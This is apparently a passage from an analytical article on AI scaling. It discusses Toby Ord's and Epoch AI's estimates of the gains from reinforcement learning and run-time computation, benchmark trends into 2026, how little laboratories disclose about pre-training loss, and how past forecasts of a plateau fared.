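Ord uses charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3 to estimate how much models gain from more reinforcement learning and from more computation at run time. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, 100 times as much computation at run time raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. The same rise took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. So a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the score about as much as tripling the length of the model's reasoning.

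Reinforcement learning at first gave large gains for little added compute only because it started with so little. The table gives the compute used for reinforcement learning as a multiple of that used for pre-training. Ord estimates that each row adds about the same gain as the one before.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training computation | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
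| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Chip makers had similar room to grow in the 1980s, when processors gave off far less heat than a fan could remove. Epoch AI gives an illustrative example: if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further, the new methods could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of further training. The saving varies with the benchmark.

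Epoch AI thinks OpenAI applied the methods to a smaller model because experiments on a large one take more time and computation, and it was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computation still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and that most of it went on things other than the final training run.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model learns so little from each attempt. In pre-training, every token shows the model what it should have predicted. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) considers a hard task that takes a million tokens to attempt and ends in success or failure. The result gives the model at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

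Longer reasoning has a different drawback, since the developer pays for it every time someone uses the model. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models wrote about 30 times as much text per answer to get most of their gain. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said in 2024 that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training. The gain is far smaller for language models. According to estimates that Ord cites, using 1,000 times as much computation at run time gives them the same benefit as only 100 times as much pre-training.

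### Capability since 2024

Epoch AI fits separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning. The index rose by about 6 points a year for models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4.5, and has risen by about 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line was nearly 5 points above the other, or about nine months' progress at the slower rate.

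The older line, extended from February 2025, would have given a score of about 145 for September 2026. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that month, about 167. The line for reasoning models, fitted only to models released by June, predicted 165.

Claude Fable 5 scored a record 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model in Epoch's data had beaten it by mid-August. Someone looking at the index that summer could easily have announced that progress had plateaued.

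The gains may be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted later models. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures, but not on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

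### What laboratories disclose about the loss

None of this shows whether pre-training loss still follows the fitted curve, and very little information about that is public. Ord notes that companies often treat the training curves of their leading models as confidential, and that OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axes of its o1 charts. Epoch AI has to estimate how much computation GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 used.

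The OpenAI employee who gave the assurance and Amodei, who made the bet, could both have seen the losses, but they work for companies that raise money on the expectation of further scaling. Sutskever had seen earlier results at OpenAI, but his new company was built around an alternative to further scaling. Readers cannot check any of these claims. Benchmark results don't settle the matter either, because a model's scores depend on its later training as well as its loss.

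A useful disclosure would need to cover a series of models trained on the same kind of text and compare the largest with a curve fitted only to the smaller ones. A single loss figure would mean little, because the loss depends on the text and on how a company splits it into tokens. Chip buyers in 2004 had better information, since Intel advertised its clock speeds and anyone could see that it had not released a 4 GHz chip.

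### How the forecasts fared

| Forecast | Cause | Point | Date | Outcome by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous staff, November 2024, in NDTV and TechCrunch: returns are diminishing | Scarce data, cost | None | Already happening | GPT-4.5 sold as a costly model with modest gains; capability then rose faster by other means |
| Sutskever, December 2024: pre-training as we know it will end | Fixed supply of text | None | None | Methods changed, but pre-training continued |
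| Mollick, November 2024: too early to speak of an end | Run-time computation barely used | None | None | Right about capability and about the reason |
| Amodei, November 2024: scaling laws will probably continue | None | None | None | Capability kept rising; the loss is not public |
| *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* | Power, land and building time | After GPT-5 | None | Growth slowed before GPT-5, largely because other training was cheaper |

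Most of those who expected scaling to run into trouble had identified a real difficulty with one input. Those who were wrong had assumed that capability depended on that input alone. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face avoided this mistake. In November 2024 she said that the bubble around human-level AI was "bursting a little bit", but that progress might need different training approaches, which is roughly what happened.

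The optimists' forecasts also had weaknesses. Amodei was betting that the trend would continue, and outsiders could not check the OpenAI employee's claim about pre-training. But the employee and Mollick both pointed to run-time computation, which turned out to matter a great deal. The forecast about power and land is hard to judge because its condition was never met. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training computation as GPT-4, while companies kept building data centres.

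### Forecasts still open

In September 2025 Epoch AI forecast that growth in the computation used for reinforcement learning could not last much more than a year. By one estimate, it was growing tenfold every four months, so starting from a hundredth of the computation used for pre-training, it would catch up in eight months. xAI published a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, ten months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has mentioned a big bet on pre-training, which is consistent with this forecast, but gave no amount.

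Ord went further, arguing in October 2025 that reinforcement learning could be scaled up cheaply by only about another factor of ten. He estimated that a developer would need a million times Grok 4's total training computation to gain as much from reinforcement learning alone as from a GPT generation. That would mean replacing each of Grok 4's 200,000 processors with five data centres of 200,000 processors each, and using five years' worth of the world's electricity. Models could still improve by reasoning for longer, but users would have to pay for the extra computation with every answer.

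In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning tenfold before it matched pre-training, and then tenfold again, because GPT-4.5 had shown that they could afford a run ten times the size of GPT-4's. He also expected new chips and better methods to help for a while.

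Ord's and Epoch AI's forecasts both give a date for the stall, attribute it to rising cost, and place it roughly at the point where reinforcement learning takes as much computation as pre-training. The weakness of Ord's forecast is that he read most of the exchange rates off a few OpenAI charts, two of which have no numbers on one axis. A better training method could change those rates, and he allows that new ideas might restart scaling.

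The point also depends on what customers will pay. Another participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* raised OpenAI's argument that revenue from better models pays for the next round of computation. If a model's work were worth a fixed hourly wage, doubling the length of task it could do would double its value, which would not cover a cost that more than doubled. The participant thought this calculation too simple, and nobody in the exchange had good evidence on how value grows with capability.

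The slight slowdown that Ord expected in 2026 has not appeared on the index so far. The record rose by about 12 points in the year to December 2025 and by about 12 more in the next nine months, although each score is uncertain by around 3 points.

His forecast for 2027 will be easier to test. Epoch's line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027. At the present rate it would reach about 184 a year later, and at half that rate about 177. But Ord warned that benchmarks which ignore cost could keep rising while developers paid for longer reasoning. A fair test would therefore also need to record the cost of each score.
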